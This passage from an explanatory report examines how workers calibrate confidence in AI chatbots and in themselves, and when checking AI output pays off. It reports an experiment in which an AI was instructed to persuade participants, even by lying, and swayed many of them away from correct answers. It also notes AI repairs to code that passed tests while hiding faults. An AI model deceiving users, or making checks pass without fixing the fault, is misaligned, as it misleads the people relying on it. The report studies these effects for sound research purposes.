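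This can make self-confidence look like two different influences. Suppose the analyst doubts her own ability on 100 tasks and feels sure of it on another 100, and is equally confident in the chatbot on all 200.

| | Doubts her ability | Feels sure of her ability |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Uses the chatbot | 90 | 50 |
| Checks its output | 45 | 35 |
| Uses its output unchecked | 45 | 15 |

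Three accurate measures of the same worker's behaviour would give different results. A survey of tasks done with AI would show that she checks 50 per cent of the time when she doubts herself and 70 per cent when she feels sure, so self-confidence goes with more checking. An advice-taking experiment would show that she uses the chatbot for 90 tasks when she doubts herself and 50 when she feels sure, so self-confidence goes with less reliance. A manager who counted every check would see the number fall from 45 to 35 as her self-confidence rose.

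People who use AI less don't necessarily judge it better. In the second event-planning experiment, people who received advice at random covered 56 per cent of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44 per cent for people who worked alone. The advice was useful in this respect, though more steps don't always make a better plan. Someone who turned it down because she felt sure of herself would probably have written a less complete plan than she could have. If the advice had been bad, the same self-confidence would have protected her. Whether self-confidence looks like good judgement or stubbornness in a study therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong.

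Confidence in AI may also look more important in the 2025 survey because participants rated it last. In the second event-planning experiment, people randomly assigned to receive AI advice were afterwards more confident in AI than people who received none, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so ratings people give after a task partly reflect what happened during it. This effect is modest and comes from receiving advice, not checking it, so it can't show how much of the survey's coefficient is due to timing.

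So far, it seems reasonable to expect people who doubt an AI's answer to look it up more often. It is much less certain that raising people's self-confidence would make them check more, because the clearest results for self-confidence concern whether people use AI and how much they know. None of the four studies directly replicates the survey by putting its questions about specific tasks to a new sample of employed adults. Akgun and Toker's study asks the most similar questions, but its participants were students and its merged score can't separate confidence in AI from self-confidence.

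| Study and participants | Task | Beliefs measured | Outcome | Result | Agrees with the 2025 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akgun and Toker, 891 students | Academic work | Three kinds of confidence, merged into one general score | Reported critical thinking | Direct link of 0.056, not significant | Cannot tell |
| Yazan and colleagues, 199 online participants | Six factual questions with a chatbot's answers | Difficulty for the chatbot and trust in chatbots, both rated afterwards | Visits to ordinary websites, from a browser log | Log-odds per standard deviation: difficulty +0.41, trust −2.72 | Yes on confidence in AI, no on general trust |
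| Same participants | Same | Same | Accepting wrong answers | Log-odds per standard deviation: difficulty −1.87, trust +0.71 | Consistent on confidence in AI, but a different outcome |
| Colombatto and colleagues, 200 US adults | Planning four events | Confidence in AI and self-confidence, both rated beforehand | Asking for AI advice | Log-odds per standard deviation: confidence in AI +1.64, self-confidence −1.68 | Opposite signs, as in the survey, but equal sizes and a different outcome |
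| Same participants | Same | Same | Including a step missing from the AI's plan | Neither belief related | No |
| Same researchers, 300 US adults | Same, with advice given at random | Same | Including three missing steps | Self-confidence +5 percentage points per standard deviation, confidence in AI unrelated | Only on self-confidence, which may reflect knowledge |
| *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals | Building a prediction model with an AI agent | Self-rated expertise, and trust in AI with comfort delegating | Reviewing the agent's work, as researchers observed it | All four careful reviewers had high expertise and were classed as trusting | Partly on self-confidence, no on confidence in AI |

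## How to test whether either confidence is deserved

A rating of 4 out of 5 for confidence in a chatbot can't be right or wrong, because it doesn't correspond to a particular success rate. Lee and colleagues had people rate their confidence in the AI and in their own ability this way, but didn't test either rating against results. A worker can test both beliefs on her own work if she states them as probabilities and counts how often she and the AI succeed. This takes some hours, and the count is weaker evidence than most people would expect.

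### Testing confidence in AI

The analyst who uses a chatbot to summarise reports could proceed like this:

1. Decide what counts as right. For example, every figure matches the report, and nothing the meeting needs is missing.
2. Write down, for each summary, the chance that it is right. Do this before checking anything.
3. Pick some of the summaries at random, perhaps one in five, and check them thoroughly against the original reports.
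4. Group the checked summaries by stated chance, and compare each group's stated chance with the share that was right.
5. Keep a separate count for each type of task, and start a new one whenever the model changes.

She should draw the random sample only after writing down her numbers. If she knows which summaries she will check, she will probably read those more carefully first. If she checks only the summaries that look odd, she learns nothing about the ones she trusts, which she would normally send on unchecked.

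The size of the unit affects the result too. If each line of a ten-line summary has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors in different lines are unrelated, the whole summary has only an 82 per cent chance of being free of errors.

She can also write down a number for her confidence in each summary before she reads it, and another after her usual quick read. The first number reflects only her confidence in AI for that task, and the second also reflects what she noticed while reading. If the second numbers fit the results no better than the first, her quick read isn't catching much, and she should lower her confidence in evaluation.

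Suppose she has now checked 50 summaries, with these invented results:

| Stated chance | Summaries | Right | Share right | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 32 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 = 6.80 |
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 7 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.20 |
| All | 50 | 39 | 78% | 9.00 |

The *Brier score*, calculated from the last column, is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 for a right summary and 0 for a wrong one. When she said 90 per cent, each right summary added 0.1², or 0.01, to the total, and each wrong one added 0.9², or 0.81. Her score is 9.00 / 50, or 0.18. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

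She was 10 points overconfident about the first group and 10 points underconfident about the second. Without the grouping, she would see only that her confidence averaged 84 per cent and that 78 per cent of the summaries were right, which looks like mild overconfidence throughout.

Her score of 0.18 is also less impressive than it looks. If she had written 78 per cent for every summary, she would have scored 0.17. She couldn't have known that percentage in advance, but the comparison shows that her two levels of confidence barely separated good summaries from bad ones, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See describe.

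*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure, expected calibration error. It averages the gaps between the stated chance of being right and the share that were right, giving larger groups more weight. The analyst's error is 0.10. If the analyst had written 78 per cent every time, it would have been a perfect 0, so someone who can't tell good output from bad can still score well. The Brier score is better for a worker who wants to know *which* outputs to trust.

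### How little 50 cases prove

If the analyst's 90 per cent were exactly right, she would find eight or more errors in 40 summaries about 4 per cent of the time. So she has some reason to think she is overconfident, but she can't say by how much, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of correct summaries runs from about 64 to 91 per cent. For the ten summaries she gave 60 per cent, the interval is nearly useless, running from 35 to 93 per cent. To estimate a share of around 80 per cent to within 5 points either way, she would have to check about 250 summaries.

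The Brier score is just as unsteady. Two fewer errors in the first group would have lowered it from 0.18 to 0.15, so an improvement of that size from one month to the next could easily be luck.

A clean record can mislead as well. A chatbot that gets one summary in ten wrong has about a 4 per cent chance of getting 30 in a row right. All these calculations also assume that errors are unrelated. If five of the analyst's eight errors came from one badly scanned report, she has learned mostly about that report and less about how often to expect errors in others.

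At 20 minutes each, 50 checks take nearly 17 hours. If five analysts each write down the chance that each summary is accurate, their team can score all five with the same 50 checks, though it learns no more about the chatbot than it would with one analyst.

Fifty cases may still be enough for a particular decision. Even at the top of the interval, about one in eleven of the summaries she was 90 per cent sure of would be wrong. If that is too many errors for the briefings she writes, she has enough data to know that she should keep checking the summaries.

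### Testing self-confidence

To test her self-confidence, the analyst has to do some tasks without AI and have someone mark them. Before writing each summary, she records the chance that it will meet the standard, and she gives the finished summary to a colleague. Ideally the colleague marks it alongside AI summaries without knowing which is which, since people may mark someone they know more leniently. The analyst should choose these tasks at random too, or she will tend to pick the ones she is good at.

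She would then have two success rates that she could compare directly, one for the chatbot and one for herself, because both would come from marked work. The difference model from the pasteurisation plant assumes that operators compare trust and self-confidence on a common scale, but a rating of 4 for the machine and a 4 for oneself may not stand for the same rate of success.

Testing takes time. If she needs a day to write a good summary, she might manage only ten in a year, and ten results would leave her with an interval as wide as the one from 35 to 93 per cent. She could test smaller pieces of work, such as finding 20 figures in a report. She would then learn whether she reads tables accurately, but not whether she picks the right points for the meeting.

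Several experiments suggest that people are bad at judging how well they do with a chatbot's help. A worker would find it much easier to ask herself this than to do the unaided work, but her answer may be wrong.

### Self-assessment after using AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the law school admission test. Each problem appeared beside a GPT-4o chat window, which participants had to consult at least once before answering. On average they got 12.98 problems right but thought they had got 16.50 right. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study, so the AI probably helped, although people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

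Most of the overestimate was present before participants began. They expected to get 15.96 problems right with AI and 11.64 without it. They also expected the AI alone to get 16.54, so they seem to have given themselves roughly the score they expected from the AI. Their estimate for working without AI was less than 2 points above the earlier group's actual score. If that group is a fair comparison, participants misjudged their work with AI more than their own ability.

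People who do badly on tests like this usually overestimate themselves the most, while people who do well slightly underestimate themselves, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, even the 22 highest scorers overestimated themselves, by 1.7 problems. The 110 lowest scorers did so by 4.5, but a gap like this can arise simply because some people were unlucky on the day, and when Fernandes and colleagues modelled the results, they found no Dunning–Kruger effect left. So a skilled worker can't assume that only her weaker colleagues overestimate themselves.

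Participants who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who rated their knowledge of AI highly did better when the chatbot was wrong. These findings can both be true, because a person can be better at getting the right answer and still be too sure that she has got it.

The published version of the research includes a second experiment with 452 people. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that half of them used AI and half did not, and that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates. Koch, who summarises both experiments, reports that people still overestimated their scores substantially, but he gives the size of the error only for the first experiment.

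These participants were judging work they had done jointly with AI. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) comes closer to measuring self-confidence, because it compared how well people thought they understood something with how well they actually understood it. Despite the title, its 85 participants were students. Each used one of four versions of an AI assistant to learn an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle. Those with the standard version felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A version built around explanations from the student's "future self" took more effort and brought perceived and actual understanding closest together. With about 21 people per version, the ranking of the four could well change in a larger study.

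However, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no such inflation. Its 704 participants predicted how many questions they would get right on a six-question final test. All five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the groups could easily be chance. People with and without AI were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. When we compare one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence rating about 75 per cent of the time in the group without AI and about 70 per cent in the group with the ordinary assistant.

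AI use doesn't inflate every kind of self-assessment, so the analyst can't just subtract a fixed amount from hers and needs the marked work to correct it.

### Saying "I don't know"

People can also misjudge whether they know enough to answer a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

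In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so answering earned money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | How AI advice appeared | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
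|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | On request, prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | On request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843) | On request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853) | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence. With no money at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Participants were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and 17 per cent of their answers with AI were right instead of 10 per cent, but they still almost never declined to answer.

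Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI wrong on purpose, so that following it could not count as sensible delegation. Their experiments show that people can stop asking themselves whether they know the answer once a plausible one is on the screen, even if they hadn't asked for it, as in experiment 4. This is a good reason for the analyst to write down her self-confidence before she opens the chatbot. The experiments don't show how much accuracy people lose in ordinary use, where the chatbot is usually more reliable.

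### Does correcting self-confidence help?

In three 2024 studies, Ma and colleagues tried to correct the self-confidence of people working with an AI that made predictions instead of writing text. In the first, people predicted incomes, rated their confidence, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They made more errors when they had been confident in a wrong prediction or unsure of a right one.

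The second study left out the AI and compared three ways of bringing people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Participants considered why their answer might be wrong, treated it as a bet, or received feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy so far. Feedback and considering why they might be wrong both worked, but participants found the latter more demanding and liked it less. The analyst gets essentially the same feedback by keeping count.

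In the third study, people with corrected self-confidence relied on the AI more rationally and performed better. They rejected good advice less often, but accepted bad advice as often as before. This makes sense, because someone who learns that she is less accurate than she thought has a reason to listen to the AI more often, but hasn't learned anything about when it is wrong. So testing self-confidence can't replace testing confidence in AI for a worker who worries mainly about passing on chatbot errors.

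In an earlier experiment, reported in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people solved logical reasoning questions with AI advice. Koch summarises the result as showing that people who overestimated themselves tended to rely on the AI too little. The researchers also tried a tutorial to correct people's view of their own performance. They suspect it helped people see how well they were doing but also gave some the illusion that they were better than the AI. A count that covers only the worker's own results could create the same illusion.

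*Designing Against Deskilling* includes a later test with an AI chatbot. Giving one group feedback about their own thinking made them delegate less to the chatbot, but it didn't make their predictions of their test scores more accurate. They underestimated their scores by 0.60 of a question, compared with 0.53 for people who had only the chatbot. Ma and colleagues' result may therefore depend on the feedback they gave, or on a task in which people make many similar predictions and can see a pattern in their mistakes.

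### How confidence in AI changes with experience

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether using an AI is enough to calibrate people's confidence in it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

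The table shows how many participants ended up with the AI's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the correct answer after each question? | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
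| 3 (106 students) | One they had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One they had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants relied much less on an AI that had been wrong when they learned the correct answers. Without this feedback, four wrong AI answers in a row made no detectable difference to their reliance (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance). Experiment 3 is the strongest evidence because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive the correct answers or not.

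Confidence in the AI mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People could not see who they were talking to, though nearly everyone talking to the AI guessed that it was an AI. On the first question, before either kind of adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. A new chatbot user may therefore start with more confidence than she has evidence for, and she will keep it unless she sees its mistakes.

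Nobody in these experiments was allowed to look anything up, and Jones and colleagues excluded the few who did. Most office workers can look things up, so they can get the feedback that participants in experiment 2 lacked, but only if they check.

People's trust ratings may also change when their behaviour doesn't. In experiment 2, people who had dealt with the always-wrong AI rated it as being incorrect more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than people who had dealt with the always-right one (3.0), but both groups followed the AI equally often.

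Feedback can also mislead people. In experiment 3, participants had answered the fifth question correctly, with average confidence of 95 per cent. After seeing the AI get four questions right, two thirds of them switched from their correct answer to its wrong one. Unlike office chatbots, this AI had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, even by lying. Still, participants gave a lot of weight to four successes, which are very little evidence, as the intervals above show.

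### Less skilled workers and rising trust

Riva and colleagues mention a study in which less skilled workers came to trust AI agents more after using them. They raise the "untested possibility" that trust grows fastest where it is least calibrated. In that study, reported in *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired 93 workers in the United States, with an average of 9.6 years of experience, to do realistic tasks from their own occupations with one of five AI agents. Of these, 76 answered questions about their attitudes before and after.

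Trust in agents to complete tasks accurately without human oversight rose by 0.58 points on average. Shao and colleagues then split participants into a more skilled and a less skilled half, based on how much they had contributed to the results of working with an agent. Trust rose by 1.03 points in the less skilled half and by 0.16 in the more skilled half (p = 0.028).

This fits Riva and colleagues' suggestion, but also a more favourable reading. Shao and colleagues also ran the agents on the same tasks without a person. The least skilled quarter of workers, together with an agent, beat the agent working alone in only 27 per cent of comparisons, while the most skilled quarter did so in 74 per cent. If a worker's involvement usually makes the result worse, she is right to think that the agent can manage without her. The comparison is somewhat circular, since the same results determined who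 counted as skilled, and AI researchers had written instructions for the agents working alone. Less skilled workers may also have started with lower trust, leaving more room for it to rise. To find out whose trust was justified, Shao and colleagues would have needed to ask workers for a probability of success on each task and compare it with the result.

### Why a new model needs a new test

Even a well-tested belief about an AI model goes out of date. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 partway through their research because the older model had been retired. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models were often right where Step 3.5 Flash had almost always been wrong, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Someone who had judged AI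 by Step 3.5 Flash would have been right to doubt the newer models on that question but too sceptical of them on most of the others.

In one of the more recent measurements of AI on professional work, Shao and colleagues had three agents work alone on 165 tasks from fields such as law, consulting and banking, and used an automated system to grade the results from 0 to 100. The table gives those scores and scores on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations on which judges compare the AI's work with an expert's. The last column gives Shao and colleagues' estimate, on a separate scale, of how much each agent contributes when it works with a person.

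| Agent and model | Score alone | Preferred to an expert's work (GDPval) | Score with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3) | 79.4 | 40.3% | 69.6 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2 Codex) | 78.0 | 49.7% | 71.3 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 77.2 | 42.5% | 74.8 |

Each agent lost a little over a fifth of the available points when it worked alone, but this isn't an error rate. An agent could get about the same average by losing points for small flaws in every task or by doing four tasks perfectly and failing the fifth completely, and a worker would need to check its output very differently in each case. Losing to an expert on GDPval doesn't mean that the work contained an error either, since it may have been correct but less useful.

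The order of the three agents also reverses between the first column and the last. The differences in the first column are small, but they suggest that a published score for a model working alone is a poor guide to how well it will do with a particular worker. *RealCLI* (2026), which tested 33 combinations of agent and model on realistic computer tasks, similarly found that agents with comparable success on the tasks could differ in how well they collaborated. It also found that the tasks were still hard for leading agents.

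Shao and colleagues' scores describe models from early 2026, so they are too old to show how far the analyst should trust the model she uses today. She can run her own version of the test with less work. She could keep 20 reports for which she has already worked out what a correct summary must contain, and have each new model summarize them. Before marking the results, she should again write down how likely she thinks the model is to be right, because she is testing her belief about the new model. With 20 reports, she can detect only large changes. If the old model got 16 right and the new one gets 18, the difference could easily be luck.

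## How to decide how much to check one output

The analyst can estimate from past results how often a chatbot gets this kind of summary wrong. Whether she should check a particular summary also depends on how much harm an error could do, how likely she is to find it, and how long checking would take.

### When a check pays

A check prevents a loss only if there is an error and the analyst finds it. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *d* the chance that she finds the error if there is one, and *L* the loss she avoids by finding it, including losses to her employer and its customers. On average, the check prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*.

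Checking also has two costs. It takes time, and she may "correct" something that was right. If *F* is the expected cost of these false corrections and *C* is the cost of her time, the check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* − *F* > *C*

Suppose the summary has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, the error would cost £2,000, and the check takes £20 of her time. If the summary is right, she has a 5 per cent chance of changing something she shouldn't, which would cost £200. *F* is then 0.95 × 0.05 × £200, or £9.50.

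If she knows the subject well enough to find 80 per cent of errors, the check saves £80 on average, or £70.50 after allowing for false corrections. The check costs £20, so she should do it. If she would find only 10 per cent of errors, the check saves £10, or £0.50 after false corrections. Her own check is then not worth making, even though an error is just as likely and would cost just as much.

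She still has a 5 per cent chance of losing £2,000. She can accept that risk, ask an expert, test the output with a tool, or not use the summary. The table compares some of these options, assuming that a colleague's check costs £60, finds 90 per cent of errors and leads to false corrections that cost £2.

| Option | Cost of check | False corrections | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
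|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it unchecked | £0 | £0 | £100 | £100 |
| Check it herself, *d* = 0.8 | £20 | £9.50 | £20 | £49.50 |
| Check it herself, *d* = 0.1 | £20 | £9.50 | £90 | £119.50 |
| Ask the colleague, *d* = 0.9 | £60 | £2 | £10 | £72 |

If she can't judge the summary herself, asking the colleague is the cheapest option. But if the chatbot saves her less than £72 compared with getting the summary written another way, she shouldn't use it.

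The same figures give a break-even error rate. If she finds 80 per cent of errors, checking pays once more than about 1.9 per cent of summaries are wrong, but that threshold rises to about 14 per cent if she finds only 10 per cent of errors. For an internal note where an error would cost £100, even the check that finds 80 per cent of errors pays only if more than a third of summaries are wrong.

### Linking the beliefs to the rule

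Confidence in AI is an estimate of 1 − *p*, and confidence in evaluation is an estimate of *d*. Self-confidence affects *d* because people who can do a task can often tell when it has been done badly. It also affects whether they choose to do the task without AI. None of these beliefs is about *L*, so the analyst may be equally confident about two summaries but need to check only one.

Many people take the stakes into account. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open questions about ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38 per cent said they always verify the output, 51 per cent selectively and 11 per cent never. A quarter described basing this decision on the likely consequences of an error.

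One participant nearly stated the whole rule. They were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. Impact corresponds to *L*, and an illogical answer suggests a higher *p*. Checking more when you know less also fits the rule if the check is to look the answer up. Someone who knows little will catch few errors by reading the answer, so comparing it with a good source can reveal more that they missed.

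People may be poor at estimating *d*. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who write code to describe one task they had done with AI and to rate the same three kinds of confidence as in the 2025 survey. Confidence in evaluation was almost unrelated to how many kinds of check people described (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to confidence in the AI (0.33) and to self-confidence (0.30). People may have left some checks out of their short written answers. But if the result is right, thinking highly of a chatbot can distort both estimates by making errors seem less likely and a quick look seem more likely to catch them. A record of past errors is a better basis for both *p* and *d*.

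Harder tasks are also harder to check. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at a German university campus. Of the 22 people who answered the question, 19 said they could verify AI answers to simple problems, 15 to difficult problems and 13 to complex ones. These are people's own assessments of their ability, and the pilot did not test them. The paper also reports an 81-point gap between how many people believed the AI's answer to the hardest problem and how many answered correctly. That figure is unreliable, because the paper gives the share of correct answers as 13 per cent in one place and 48 per cent in another.

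### How long to check

The analyst can also choose between reading for two minutes and reading for twenty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. The chance of finding an error rises quickly in the first few minutes and then levels off. In his example, an error that is present takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, but costs 10 hours if it gets through. Checking then stops paying when fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. Above that, the best number of minutes is 5 × ln(*p* / 0.0085):

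| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | none |
| 1% | 1 minute |
| 5% | 9 minutes |
| 10% | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 16 minutes |

Doubling the error rate adds only about three and a half minutes of checking, so a rough estimate of *p* is often good enough. Large mistakes in the estimate do matter, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain an error. If the analyst thinks only 1 per cent do, she checks for less than a minute and loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors. If she thinks every draft contains an error, she checks for about 24 minutes but loses only 7 on average. So when she is unsure about a chatbot, she should lean towards checking, at least where missed errors take up this much time.

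In this model, a better AI mostly makes the work faster, not more accurate. Someone who checks optimally lets through errors at the same rate, 0.85 per cent, whether the AI gets 5 or 20 per cent of drafts wrong, because she checks the less accurate AI's drafts for longer. To be 95 per cent confident that the AI is good enough to use without checking, she would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

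The model leaves out false corrections, which would make checking somewhat less worthwhile. Lijo also tested the model only on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

### Four combinations of confidence

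A worker often has only a rough sense of whether the AI is good at a task and whether she is good at it herself. This table lists the mistakes to expect based on the rule and the earlier studies, but nobody has counted how common each one is.

| Confidence in AI | Self-confidence | Typical mistake | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Skimming, and assuming that any error would have stood out | Choose the most important claims before reading, and look them up |
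| High | Low | Accepting the output because nothing seems wrong with it | Accept it if the stakes are low; otherwise get an outside check |
| Low | High | Rewriting good output or changing correct details | Do the task alone if that is quicker than checking; otherwise change only what a source or test shows to be wrong |
| Low | Low | Using the output anyway, or rereading it without being able to judge it | If the stakes are high, ask an expert to do the task, or use AI only for parts that someone can test |

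When both are high, the analyst may still not know the detail that is wrong. She may know that complaints fell last year without knowing whether they fell by 11 or 12 per cent. She can find the correct figure by opening the report, but not by reading the summary more carefully.

Many beginners probably have high confidence in AI and low confidence in themselves. In the coding survey, people with less than about four years of programming experience tended to rate the AI above themselves, while more experienced people tended to rate themselves above the AI. Yet the number of checks they described did not vary with experience. If beginners are worse at spotting faults, they will catch fewer errors with the same number of checks. A beginner should therefore use an output's purpose to decide whether it needs outside checking, and decide before she reads it, because a fluent answer could convince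 her that it doesn't.

A worker who trusts herself and doubts the AI should compare how long it would take to check the output with how long it would take to do the work herself. If checking a summary would take 40 minutes and writing one would take 30, she should write it. If she does check, she should be careful not to "correct" things that were already right, since someone who expects errors may keep making changes until she feels she has found one.

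When the stakes are high and a worker has low self-confidence, she needs a check that doesn't depend on her own judgement, whatever she thinks of the AI. An outside check costs less per person when many people will use the output. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, recommends that a named tutor check the materials before release instead of leaving this to students. If the check takes £60 of a tutor's time and 300 students use the materials, it costs 20p per student.

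Low self-confidence doesn't always mean a low *d*, however, because people can often test something they couldn't have made. One researcher in the coding survey used AI to write a function whose mathematics they didn't fully understand. They tested it on a set of cases and confirmed that it returned the results they expected.

### Checking different kinds of output

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks made within the conversation with the AI from checks that use independent evidence. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer is the first kind, and it may give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. The second kind compares the answer with a separate source, such as a hand calculation, an original document or another person.

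| Output | Useful check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Open the original source, not a page that repeats the claim | Errors in the source; relevant facts that the AI left out |
| Code | Run it on a small made-up input with a known answer | Unusual inputs; security weaknesses |
| Analysis | Recalculate a result by another method | Unsuitable data; the wrong question |
| Summary | List the source's main points first, then compare | Errors in details that are not on the list |
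| Advice | Ask someone experienced whether its assumptions hold in this case | Better options that neither the AI nor the adviser considered |

For facts, people mostly compare the AI's answer with other online sources. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, a quarter said they checked results against other sources, often through a search engine. A few compared answers from several AI tools. Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have learned the same common mistake.

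People most often check code by running it. In the coding survey, 53 per cent of accounts mentioned this, while only about 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent review by another person. How much a successful run proves depends on the task. If someone asked for thicker lines on a graph, looking at the graph may be enough. But code that merges two datasets can run without an error and still drop a tenth of the rows. One researcher avoided this problem by running the code on two small made-up files with an obvious right answer.

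Repairs to broken code are particularly hard to judge by running the code, because the error message may disappear whether the AI fixed the fault or removed the step that revealed it. In 31 of the 88 accounts of fixing errors, running the code was the only check.

Tests supplied by someone else can also give false reassurance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used "silent defects" in an experiment on supervising a coding agent. These faults break a less obvious requirement but pass all the visible checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 36 people supervising such an agent, who missed silent defects while feeling confident. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem in security, where AI agents' repairs passed their tests but left a weakness in place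 or introduced a new one. So before running a test, a programmer should ask which fault would make it fail.

An analysis can satisfy every stated condition and still be wrong. In one problem from the pilot by Huemmer and colleagues, people had to find the most profitable mix of two products, with a limit of 100 units in total. Many answered 80 of product A and 20 of product B, which makes a profit of 4,600. Someone who checked this plan against the conditions would find nothing wrong, but making 100 of product A earns 5,000. To find the mistake, they would have to try a different plan.

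People may not realise that there is anything to check in a summary. Some participants who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify AI output also said they relied on its summaries uncritically. The analyst should look at the original report before she reads the summary, because afterwards she may take the summary's choice of points for granted. Advice is even harder to check, because its quality may not become clear for months. An adviser can at least ask whether the advice assumes a budget, deadline or legal position that the worker doesn't have.

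### Errors that don't look wrong

Checking only the output that looks suspicious saves time. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 99 of 890 people said they did this. The researchers warn that people who do this may not check output whose only errors are hard to spot.

The rule shows how much reassurance to take from a summary that looks normal. Suppose 5 per cent of summaries contain an error, and that half of the summaries with errors look odd, as do 5 per cent of those without. If a summary looks fine, the chance that it contains an error falls from 5 to 2.7 per cent. That is still above the 1.9 per cent at which the £20 check pays, so the analyst should check the summary anyway, provided that she compares it with the report and doesn't just reread it.

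People also miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who reported the effect in visual searches in 2005 and in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. Adding reviewers may not help much because, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), reviewers who all see few errors may come to miss the same ones.

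*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that more accurate output can take more effort to verify because the remaining errors are rarer. The size of the effect may be different for summaries, since reading one differs from searching an X-ray image of a suitcase. But someone who has read fifty correct summaries may well read the next one less attentively, in which case *d* in the rule would fall along with *p*. A method that doesn't rely on noticing errors, such as ticking off each figure against the report, should be less affected.

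Random spot checks help in a different way because they can include claims that nobody suspects. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how strongly a passed spot check suggests that a document is correct. Suppose a document is equally likely to be entirely right or to contain exactly two false claims, and a reviewer checks five claims at random and finds no errors.

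| Claims in the document | Chance that five checks miss both errors | Chance that the document is sound after passing | Checks needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
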